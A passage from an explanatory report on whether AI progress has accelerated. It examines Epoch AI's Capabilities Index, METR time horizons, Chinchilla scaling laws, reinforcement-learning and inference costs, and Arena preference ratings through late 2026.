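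The date of the bend is much less certain than the change of pace. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. That looks odd if reasoning models caused the acceleration, but it is partly due to the method. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a sudden jump, so a jump in late 2024 pulls the bend towards an earlier date.

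In its September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI no longer required the lines for reasoning models and other models to meet. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year and the other line rises 6, the rates reported earlier. The reasoning line starts in September 2024, almost 5 points above the other, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

But the figure of 6 points a year averages two very different years. Non-reasoning models gained almost nothing between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then 11.1 points in the 12 months from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. The pace had therefore picked up before reasoning models arrived. From o1 to Claude Fable 5, the best score rose by about 13 points a year, only slightly faster than the 11.1 points non-reasoning models gained in their second year. Much of the difference between 6 and 14 points a year comes from the flat year, and if 2023 was unusually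 slow, it overstates what reasoning models added.

### Testing eight curves on four measures

Anyone can find a bend in a noisy line after the fact. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, describes a harder test, in which curves fitted to earlier results had to predict later ones. It covered four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5
- METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale
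- a mathematics index, which combines FrontierMath, the hardest part of MATH, and several sets of contest problems
- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a version of the machine-learning test

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is time and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | a + bt | the same pace throughout |
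| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | a jump and a change of pace |
| Piecewise linear | one line, or two with a bend | possibly a new pace from some date |
| Log-augmented linear | a + t(b + c ln t) | a slowly rising pace |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | a steadily rising pace |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | a rising pace |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | a pace that grows by a fixed percentage |
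| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | an infinite score at a finite date |

For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its errors in predicting later scores. Then they added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process up to the present. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

The choice of data could affect the result, so the researchers prepared each dataset in four ways. One version included only models that set a record, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used the best score available on each day, one of them with a smooth rise between records. This smoothed version guards against mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress. The main conclusions held for all four. The researchers also checked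 whether leaving out single observations, or short blocks of days, would change which curve fit best.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split predicted best, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. Several curves with a continuously rising pace predicted nearly as well. The study therefore provides strong evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence about whether it is still speeding up.

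Some features of the design favoured that result. The researchers defined the reasoning split already knowing when reasoning models had appeared, and most of the other curves can represent a rising pace but not a gradually falling one. Still, a single straight line was among the candidates, and it should have come out best if the pace had stayed the same. The three measures also overlap, since the ECI includes mathematics benchmarks, so they aren't three independent confirmations.

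On WeirdML V2, by contrast, a single straight line fit best, with models improving at a constant pace and no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their recent reinforcement learning on that kind of work. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

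Epoch AI warns that the three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. Progress on WeirdML V2, an automatically graded programming test, was steady. This isn't evidence of a slowdown, but it suggests that the acceleration didn't reach every kind of programming.

### METR's time horizon

METR's measure is a useful check because its unit, the time a skilled person needs, has a meaning outside the test. METR's results on its original set of tasks, which Epoch AI reproduces, also include a slow stretch after GPT-4. GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in March 2023, and 15 months later the record was only 8.6 minutes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 18.7 minutes in June 2024, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes in November 2025.

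The horizon doubled about every eight and a half months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about every four months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. These figures depend on the choice of endpoints, and Epoch AI's fit gives a milder acceleration of 40%, starting in October 2024. On METR's newer set of tasks, the doubling time from 2023 onward is 129 days, according to Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a dashboard of AI statistics.

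The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 130 days. The agreement is partly circular, because the conversion comes from comparing the two measures over much of the same period.

Horizon estimates become very uncertain for the best models. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 was from under two hours to over 20. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR thought the upper end was probably noise from limited test data, and that the model's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The large gain at a 50% success rate therefore didn't mean that users could rely on the model for much longer tasks.

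Globaia reports that the record time horizon had reached about 17 hours by April 2026, but notes METR's warning that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The time horizon is good evidence of acceleration up to about 16 hours, but not of whether the pace has risen or fallen since.

### Whether a point is always worth the same

In theory, a 10-point gain on the ECI should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but Epoch AI says that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. The steps are equal only if the formula describes every benchmark well. A gain near a score of 126 depends largely on older exams, and one near 160 on much harder tests. Whether the two gains represent equal progress is partly a matter of definition.

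The acceleration would disappear entirely, though, only if a point gained since 2024 represented about half as much progress as an earlier one. That is less plausible because METR's time horizon, which uses a different scale, also rose faster after the first half of 2024.

Another difficulty is that one number has to represent many skills. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* supports using one number, as it finds that 17 benchmarks rank models similarly. The median rank correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

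That agreement is weaker support than it looks, because a large model from 2025 beats a small one from 2023 at nearly everything. This raises all the correlations even if some skills are improving much faster than others. For instance, GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on the index but recalled fewer facts on SimpleQA, so someone who mainly wants a model that remembers facts would choose the wrong one by relying on the index.

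*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes a version of the ECI that gives each model four scores instead of one, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-and-answer tests. Models have passed every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but human experts still lead on fluid intelligence. These positions are approximate because four of the ten runs settled on a somewhat different solution. Still, the differences between the scales are a good reason not to treat a rise in the ECI as a rise in every capability.

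### Whether the speed-up was a one-off

The acceleration could have come from an inexpensive way to improve models that developers have now used up. The first reasoning models needed little reinforcement learning compared with pretraining, so developers could multiply it several times over without raising the total cost much. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, multiplying it again makes the total cost much higher.

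Developers may have reached that stage quickly. According to the notes in Epoch AI's dataset, o3 used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. xAI's Grok 4 came out three months later, in July 2025, and a slide from its launch implied 100%. Epoch AI thought the true share was between 10% and 100%.

That explanation seems incomplete, because it implies that progress should have slowed soon afterwards. The best score instead rose by 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year. A single jump doesn't fit the longer record either. Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 and adding the initial jump of almost 5 points gives a score of about 148, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The speed-up lasted at least until June 2026, although other sources of improvement may have taken over from early reinforcement learning.

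### Whether the benchmarks flatter the models

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, according to its FAQ. The last two criteria introduce the selection bias described earlier, which the index can't correct.

Companies can also publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report bad results as well as good ones. It has no remedy for developers training a model to do well on a particular benchmark, and it accepts that the index overestimates such models. If developers did much more of this from 2024 onward, the index could show a false acceleration.

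They may have done so, because most benchmarks consist of checkable tasks that suit reinforcement learning. Naam's comparison of METR's trend with OpenAI's real research work is consistent with this. The acceleration is well supported for tasks that a machine can grade, but much less certain for ordinary office work.

### Is it a trend in text?

Epoch AI publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but not for text-only tasks. The general index includes many tests that need no images. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions GSM8K, MMLU, HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending to a passage) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Measuring the effect of any tests that need images would require refitting the index without them, which is possible because Epoch AI has published its code.

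Until then, the closest thing to a text-only trend is the mathematics index from the April 2026 study. FrontierMath and the other named problem sets are almost entirely text, and the index accelerated along with the ECI. DeepSeek's text-only models also improved, from 133.1 points in December 2024 to 146.5 a year later, though about half of that gain came in a single step when the company added long reasoning. Better image understanding can't explain either result, but these results don't show how fast a text-only version of the whole index would have risen.

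### The latest scores, inside and outside the companies

Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, at 174 on the ECI. Epoch AI's September table ends at 162.5, so this would be a gain of more than 11 points in five months. The trend line Epoch AI fitted in September predicts a record of about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. A score of 174 would be at the top of that range and roughly five months ahead of the trend.

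The figure needs to be confirmed against Epoch AI's own data. Globaia gives GPT-4 a score of 122 for March 2023, but Epoch AI's September table lists the March version at 126.2 and the June version at 122. Globaia may have mixed up the versions, or Epoch AI may have recalculated the index since, which can change every score except the two anchors.

The public record rose by 12.2 points from GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to the end of August 2026, or between 13 and 14 points a year, which is no faster than before. If the score of 174 is right, however, the pace since October 2025 has been over 20 points a year.

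METR reported a similar acceleration inside Anthropic on 5 November 2026, after its researchers examined internal data there for 11 weeks. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express quotes the report. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Globaia gives the rates as about 15 points a year before that date and 29 since. METR estimates more broadly that the pace of Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

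These points are not directly comparable with the public ones, because Anthropic added many internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's data. The analysis also includes unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks the acceleration is real and alarming, but accepts that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. According to Globaia, adding other companies' models cuts the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic may have trailed its rivals in 2025 and then caught up, in which case the lower figure better describes the field.

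METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It also says that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low, which would make any later period look fast. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of the estimate.

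## What training-scale laws predict, and what larger models delivered

Benchmarks and indices show how good models have become, but not how much training effort each improvement took. People were disappointed in late 2024 mostly because OpenAI had put a very large training effort into Orion, and testers found it only modestly better than GPT-4. Researchers had been predicting how much such efforts would improve models since 2020, precisely enough to check whether Orion fell short.

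### The Chinchilla law

Kaplan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that a model predicts text better as its developers add parameters, data and computing power, with smoothly diminishing returns. They advised developers to use most of any additional compute to train a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times as large but trained on only 1.8 times as much text.

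Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that this left large models short of text. Model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They summarised their results in a formula that researchers usually call the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment). It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is from its limited training. A and B set how large these terms are,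 and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their advice, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so increasing both tenfold requires about a hundred times as much compute.

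| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

With the published constants, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12 and the second by 0.06. The law therefore predicted diminishing returns from the start, as *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out about Kaplan's version. Finding that the latest hundredfold increase lowered the loss by less than the one before supports the law.

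The last column uses corrected constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula, giving E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The original fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding β made the errors worse. The published constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. The correction also raises the loss floor, E, so Chinchilla was already closer to it than the published constants suggest. Each hundredfold increase in compute still removes roughly half of the avoidable loss.

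The general shape of the scaling laws has held up better than their exact numbers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the Chinchilla advice is robust to changes in the analysis. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that choices about training and curve fitting can change the conclusions. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also cites evidence that laws fitted to small models are unreliable. The largest models behind the Chinchilla law had about 16 billion parameters, so the bottom row of the table extrapolates more than 400-fold.

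### From loss to ability

The law predicts a model's loss but not how well the model will do the tasks people use it for. Chinchilla shows how much a small difference in loss can matter. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with Gopher, an older model with four times as many parameters, trained with about the same compute on far less text. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, only about 0.06 more than for Chinchilla, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Some of that gain may have come from a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training.

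Small changes in loss can matter because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy. If a drop of 0.06 falls entirely on the 2% of tokens where the model needs a fact or a step of reasoning, the loss on those tokens falls by 3, which makes the right token about 20 times as probable. Users would not notice the same drop if it came from slightly better guesses about which synonym a writer will choose.

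Long tasks can also magnify small gains in accuracy. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 13% of attempts. At 99% per step, that rises to 37%.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate the claim that errors fall as compute grows from the claim that new abilities then emerge. The first claim is testable, but they argue that the second isn't, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. The scaling law therefore can't guarantee that a larger model will reason better, though a flattening loss curve doesn't rule this out.

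### What Orion and GPT-4.5 delivered

Orion was the best-known test of how much a larger pretraining run could still improve a model. Two former employees said that OpenAI had originally meant it to be GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement expected of a model with that name (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* adds that Orion's improvements were in language.

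Dataconomy (2024) reported that Orion had matched GPT-4 after 20% of its training, and inferred that the remaining 80% was unlikely to add much. The Chinchilla law suggests that the rest could still help, since going from a fifth of the training text to all of it should cut the third term of the formula by 36% with the published constants, or 44% with the corrected ones. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that loss measured partway through a run is higher than the final loss of a shorter run, because developers make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of training. Orion may therefore have been better at 20% than its results suggested.

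OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and the scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025).

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
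| MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every benchmark listed, by a wide margin in science and mathematics and a small one in programming and multilingual tasks. It scored lower than o1, OpenAI's larger reasoning model, on graduate-level science in Epoch AI's tests, but Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet* reports that it scored slightly higher than o1 on SWE-Lancer. On SimpleQA's factual questions, GPT-4.5 gave wrong answers 37.1% of the time, compared with 44% for o1 and 61.8% for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 rarely declined to answer, so it made fewer errors than GPT-4o because it answered more questions correctly.

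However, Epoch AI infers from GPT-4o's price and speed that it was probably a much smaller model than GPT-4. With GPT-4o as the baseline, the table doesn't show the effect of a known increase in compute.

tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tried to measure that directly. Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Because Meta's methods changed little in that time, differences between the models mostly reflect pretraining compute. Extending that trend to a model with ten times GPT-4's compute, the blogger found that GPT-4.5 did about as well as predicted or better. The test is somewhat generous to GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had nearly two years after GPT-4 to improve its methods as well as its budget.

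The factor of ten also helps explain the employees' disappointment. Earlier GPT generations each used about 100 times as much compute as the one before. By the published constants, a hundredfold increase removes about half of the avoidable loss, while a tenfold increase removes about 29%. People who compared Orion with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were expecting a tenfold increase to bring the improvement of a hundredfold one.

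GPT-4.5 was still poor value. Kahn reports that it cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to developers. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model and saw this as a disaster. Larger pretraining runs still improved models, but by early 2025 developers had cheaper ways to get many of the same gains.

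### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, reversing the pattern of earlier generations. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The methods behind reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training using the new methods matches one that cost about $200 million to pretrain. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

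OpenAI could have applied the new post-training to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments while rivals were gaining ground. The comparison also covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total computing for research, including experiments, was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

Other developers made similar choices. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times its training compute. The evidence against scaling up pretraining therefore comes from very few large runs, and most of the progress after 2023 happened without them. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon take up too much of the budget to keep growing with so little extra compute.

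### Hooker's case against size

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the field has overrated model size for years. Governments had already adopted compute thresholds, rules that single out models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, so Hooker (2024) asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* whether bigger is always better. She argues in a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast, and that better algorithms increasingly make up for smaller size.

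Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger, older ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. She also found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, as Dubach (2026) reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*.

Parameter counts exaggerate the contrast, because developers have trained small models on far more text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion. Llama had less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much training compute. The Chinchilla formula still predicts a lower loss for Falcon (1.88, against 1.95 for Llama), so longer training can't fully explain Llama's lead. Better data and methods, which the formula leaves out, probably account for much of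 it.

The small models in these comparisons are also newer, so the comparisons don't show that size has stopped helping. Among the Llama 3 models, which share similar methods, performance still rose with compute. Hooker argues more convincingly that a developer can make large gains without a larger model. If so, disappointing returns from size are weak evidence about whether progress as a whole has slowed.

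### How much text is left

The Chinchilla law assumes that developers can always find more text. Hoffmann and colleagues' second method compares models of different sizes trained with equal compute. The table shows what this method implies for larger models.

| Parameters | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 175 billion (the size of GPT-3) | 4.3 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 26.5 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 292 trillion |

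In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human-written text was about 300 trillion tokens, with a wide margin of error, and that developers would use it up sometime between 2026 and 2032. A 10-trillion-parameter model trained by the Chinchilla recipe would need nearly all of it.

Developers could reach the limit sooner because they often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that will serve a model to millions of people saves money by training a smaller one for longer. Llama-3 8B, for example, was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Many current models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which saves compute, but *Slowdown After 2028* argues that such models need more data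 to make the best use of a given budget.

TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) says OpenAI set up a team to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data became scarcer. The AI100 panel also counts data among the limits on scaling. Developers have three main remedies.

Developers can train on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times because it is a good source. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as fresh text, after which the benefit faded. Compute grows with the square of the data when model size grows in proportion, so four passes would allow about 16 times as much compute as one. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a new formula for training with scarce data and reports that it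 predicts results more accurately than either Chinchilla's or Muennighoff's.

Developers can also use models to generate training text. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models, though it described this as a way to improve the model's conversation and understanding of instructions, not as a replacement for human text. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter, argues that a system can improve indefinitely by training on its own output in a game like Go, where the rules determine who won, and perhaps to some extent in code. In translation, no rule determines which version is better, so errors can pass into the next model's training data. That fits Stanford HAI's finding that synthetic text has not replaced human text in pretraining.

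The third remedy is to train on images, audio and video, which are plentiful. This helps with text tasks only if what a model learns from them carries over to language, which joint-training experiments try to measure.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning is another way around the shortage of text, since it needs problems and a way to check answers instead of more documents. Models trained this way learn habits such as checking a calculation or abandoning a failed approach. These habits take more tokens, but they also make it worthwhile to use more tokens on an answer.

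Accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of that extra inference compute. On OpenAI's chart for o1, accuracy on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% as inference compute increased a hundredfold, or about 30 points for each tenfold increase. Going from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but costs ten times as much. This can't continue indefinitely because scores stop at 100%, and on some tests they level off well before that.

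Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds beyond making a model more reliable. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which a model without reinforcement learning, given enough attempts at each problem, caught up with a version that had it. If reinforcement learning only makes rare successes common, the pretrained model limits what it can achieve. Epoch AI, however, thinks reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of inference compute would have made possible before, including many of METR's.

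These two kinds of compute gave developers another way to improve models just as larger pretraining runs were becoming less attractive. The timing is consistent with the faster rise in reasoning models' ECI scores.

### Ord's warning about cost

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) that this source of improvement is expensive and will soon weaken. In an earlier analysis, Ord (2025) attributed 82%, 63% and 92% of the gains on three benchmarks to longer reasoning, and the rest to better answers at the same length. Reinforcement learning added perhaps 1% to the one-time cost of training the first reasoning models, but using about 30 times as many tokens makes every answer about 30 times as expensive.

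Ord then compared the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is half as steep, so matching the gain from inference takes twice as many powers of ten, or 10,000 times as much training compute. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows a similar slope.

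Ord estimates that matching the improvement from a whole GPT generation would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Each generation used 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, and two earlier estimates suggest that getting the same improvement from inference takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. For reinforcement learning, Ord doubles the powers of ten, from three to six. The first millionfold increase started from almost nothing. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, as xAI implied for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total training cost by 5.5. Ord thought there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5 before cheap gains ran out.

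Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning accounts for much of the gain but disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the claim that the added cost will last. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the cheaper models, which tend to be more brittle.

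The reply to the 10,000-fold figure is stronger. Ord read the slopes from a handful of points on a chart whose horizontal axis has no numbers, and better training methods can change those slopes. Epoch AI cites one method that improved more than twice as fast as a common alternative, though at much smaller scales. If reinforcement learning at large companies became twice as efficient in this sense, Ord's millionfold increase would shrink to a thousandfold one, which would still be expensive but not obviously out of reach.

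Falling prices don't fully answer Ord's point about inference, because the most capable model may still be expensive when it first appears. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether agents handle longer tasks only because companies spend more and more on each one. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* replies that a bigger job naturally costs more. If an AI system does a $100 job for $5 and a $1,000 job for $50, its cost relative to a person's hasn't changed. Only a rise in that ratio would mean the improvement came from extra inference compute.

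A 2026 analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that successive leading models cost about the same fraction of the cost of human labour at their 50% time horizons. When the analysis capped spending at one thirty-second of the human cost, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. These results make it unlikely that the recent gains came simply from higher spending per task, at least on the software-heavy tasks that METR uses.

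They don't show that reinforcement learning will stay cheap to expand. Ord expected only slight slowing in 2026 and more noticeable slowing from 2027, so the continued rise in the best ECI score up to mid-2026 doesn't contradict his forecast.

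## What users and working professionals notice

Most of the measured acceleration is in code and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Many people use language models for other things, such as drafting letters, summarising contracts or asking for advice. These tasks have no answer key, so researchers have to ask people which answer they prefer, or whether they would accept the model's work.

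### How an Arena rating works

Arena, a website formerly known as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, has collected millions of such judgments. A visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to Arena (2026), visitors had cast 9.2 million votes on 427 models in its text category by 22 November 2026. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings:

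share preferring the newer model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_old − R_new) ÷ 400))

R_old and R_new are the two models' ratings. A lead of 13 points means voters prefer the newer model 52% of the time, and a lead of 44 points means 56%. The formula is essentially the Rasch model again, with a rival model in place of the exam question. Only differences between ratings matter, since adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

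### The top rating since 2023

The table combines ratings from Stanford HAI (May 2023, February 2025 and March 2026), LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* (October 2025) and Arena's own pages (September and November 2026).

| Date | Top text model | Rating | Points gained per quarter since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 | 1,322 | – |
| February 2025 | o1 | 1,405 | 12 |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,451 | 17 |
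| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | 31 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1,506 | 2 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 | 32 |

The top rating rose about twice as fast in the 13 months after February 2025 as in the 21 months before. It then barely moved for six months, until Google's Gemini 4 models raised it by 21 points in two months. Gaps of a few points mean little, because Stanford HAI gives Claude Opus 4.6 a rating of 1,503 in one place and about 1,510 in another.

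Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-4 by 205 points, so voters should prefer it about 76% of the time. GPT-4 led Google's best model by the same margin in early 2023. By this measure, someone who switched from Google's model to GPT-4 at that time gained as much in one day as a GPT-4 user who always moved to the top-rated model has gained since.

Obegi (2026), who runs an AI hedge fund, uses Arena data to argue that AI's intelligence is reaching a plateau. He estimates that the top rating rose about 44 points a quarter in early 2025, 18 by late 2025 and 13 in February 2026, but doesn't explain how he calculated these rates. The first figure is plausible, since Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025 and its October rating was 46 points above o1's in February. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was still on top in October, and the top rating then rose 52 points in five months. Even if the site recalculated its scale in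 between, these figures don't fit a steady decline. The top rating rises in jumps, so a quarterly rate depends heavily on where the quarter begins.

Obegi also says that intelligence improved by roughly 18% from GPT-4 to early 2026, because the top rating rose from about 1,274 to 1,505. But the rating scale has no true zero, so a percentage increase makes no sense. By the formula above, a 231-point lead means voters prefer the newer model 79% of the time.

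### Why a better model may not win many more votes

An Arena rating has no fixed maximum, but easy prompts can limit how far a new model pulls ahead of its predecessor. Suppose the new model gives a clearly better answer to one prompt in ten, a hard one, and voters see no difference on the other nine and choose at random. They will prefer the new model 55% of the time, which gives it a lead of 35 points. Getting even better at the hard prompts can't increase that lead unless voters also start to see a difference on the easy ones.

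Voters may also fail to recognise the better answer. If a new model gives better legal advice 70% of the time and voters always pick the better advice, the model should lead by 147 points. If they pick it only 60% of the time, the lead shrinks to 28 points. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a sceptical paper published in October 2026, argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well models do sustained work.

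Arena's other rankings support this explanation. On chat prompts about software and IT, only 22 points separate the first model from the fifteenth. In Arena's index for agents that carry out coding tasks, the gap between first and fifteenth is 258 points, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 196. In ordinary text chat, Carbon leads Fable by 25. The agent index uses a different scale, so its points aren't equivalent to chat points, but models that look almost the same in chat can differ a lot on longer work.

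Easy prompts can't fully explain the flat stretch in 2026, though. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that in May the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons between two models. These chats tend to have longer and harder prompts, which should make it easier to tell models apart, but the top rating still hardly moved until the autumn.

Competition also affects what users notice. The best models from the top four companies were about 97 rating points apart in early 2025 and fewer than 25 apart in March 2026. At 25 points, people prefer the better model only 54% of the time, so switching companies makes little difference. Such a small gap can make a new release seem unimpressive, as it did with GPT-5, but it doesn't explain why the top rating would rise more slowly.

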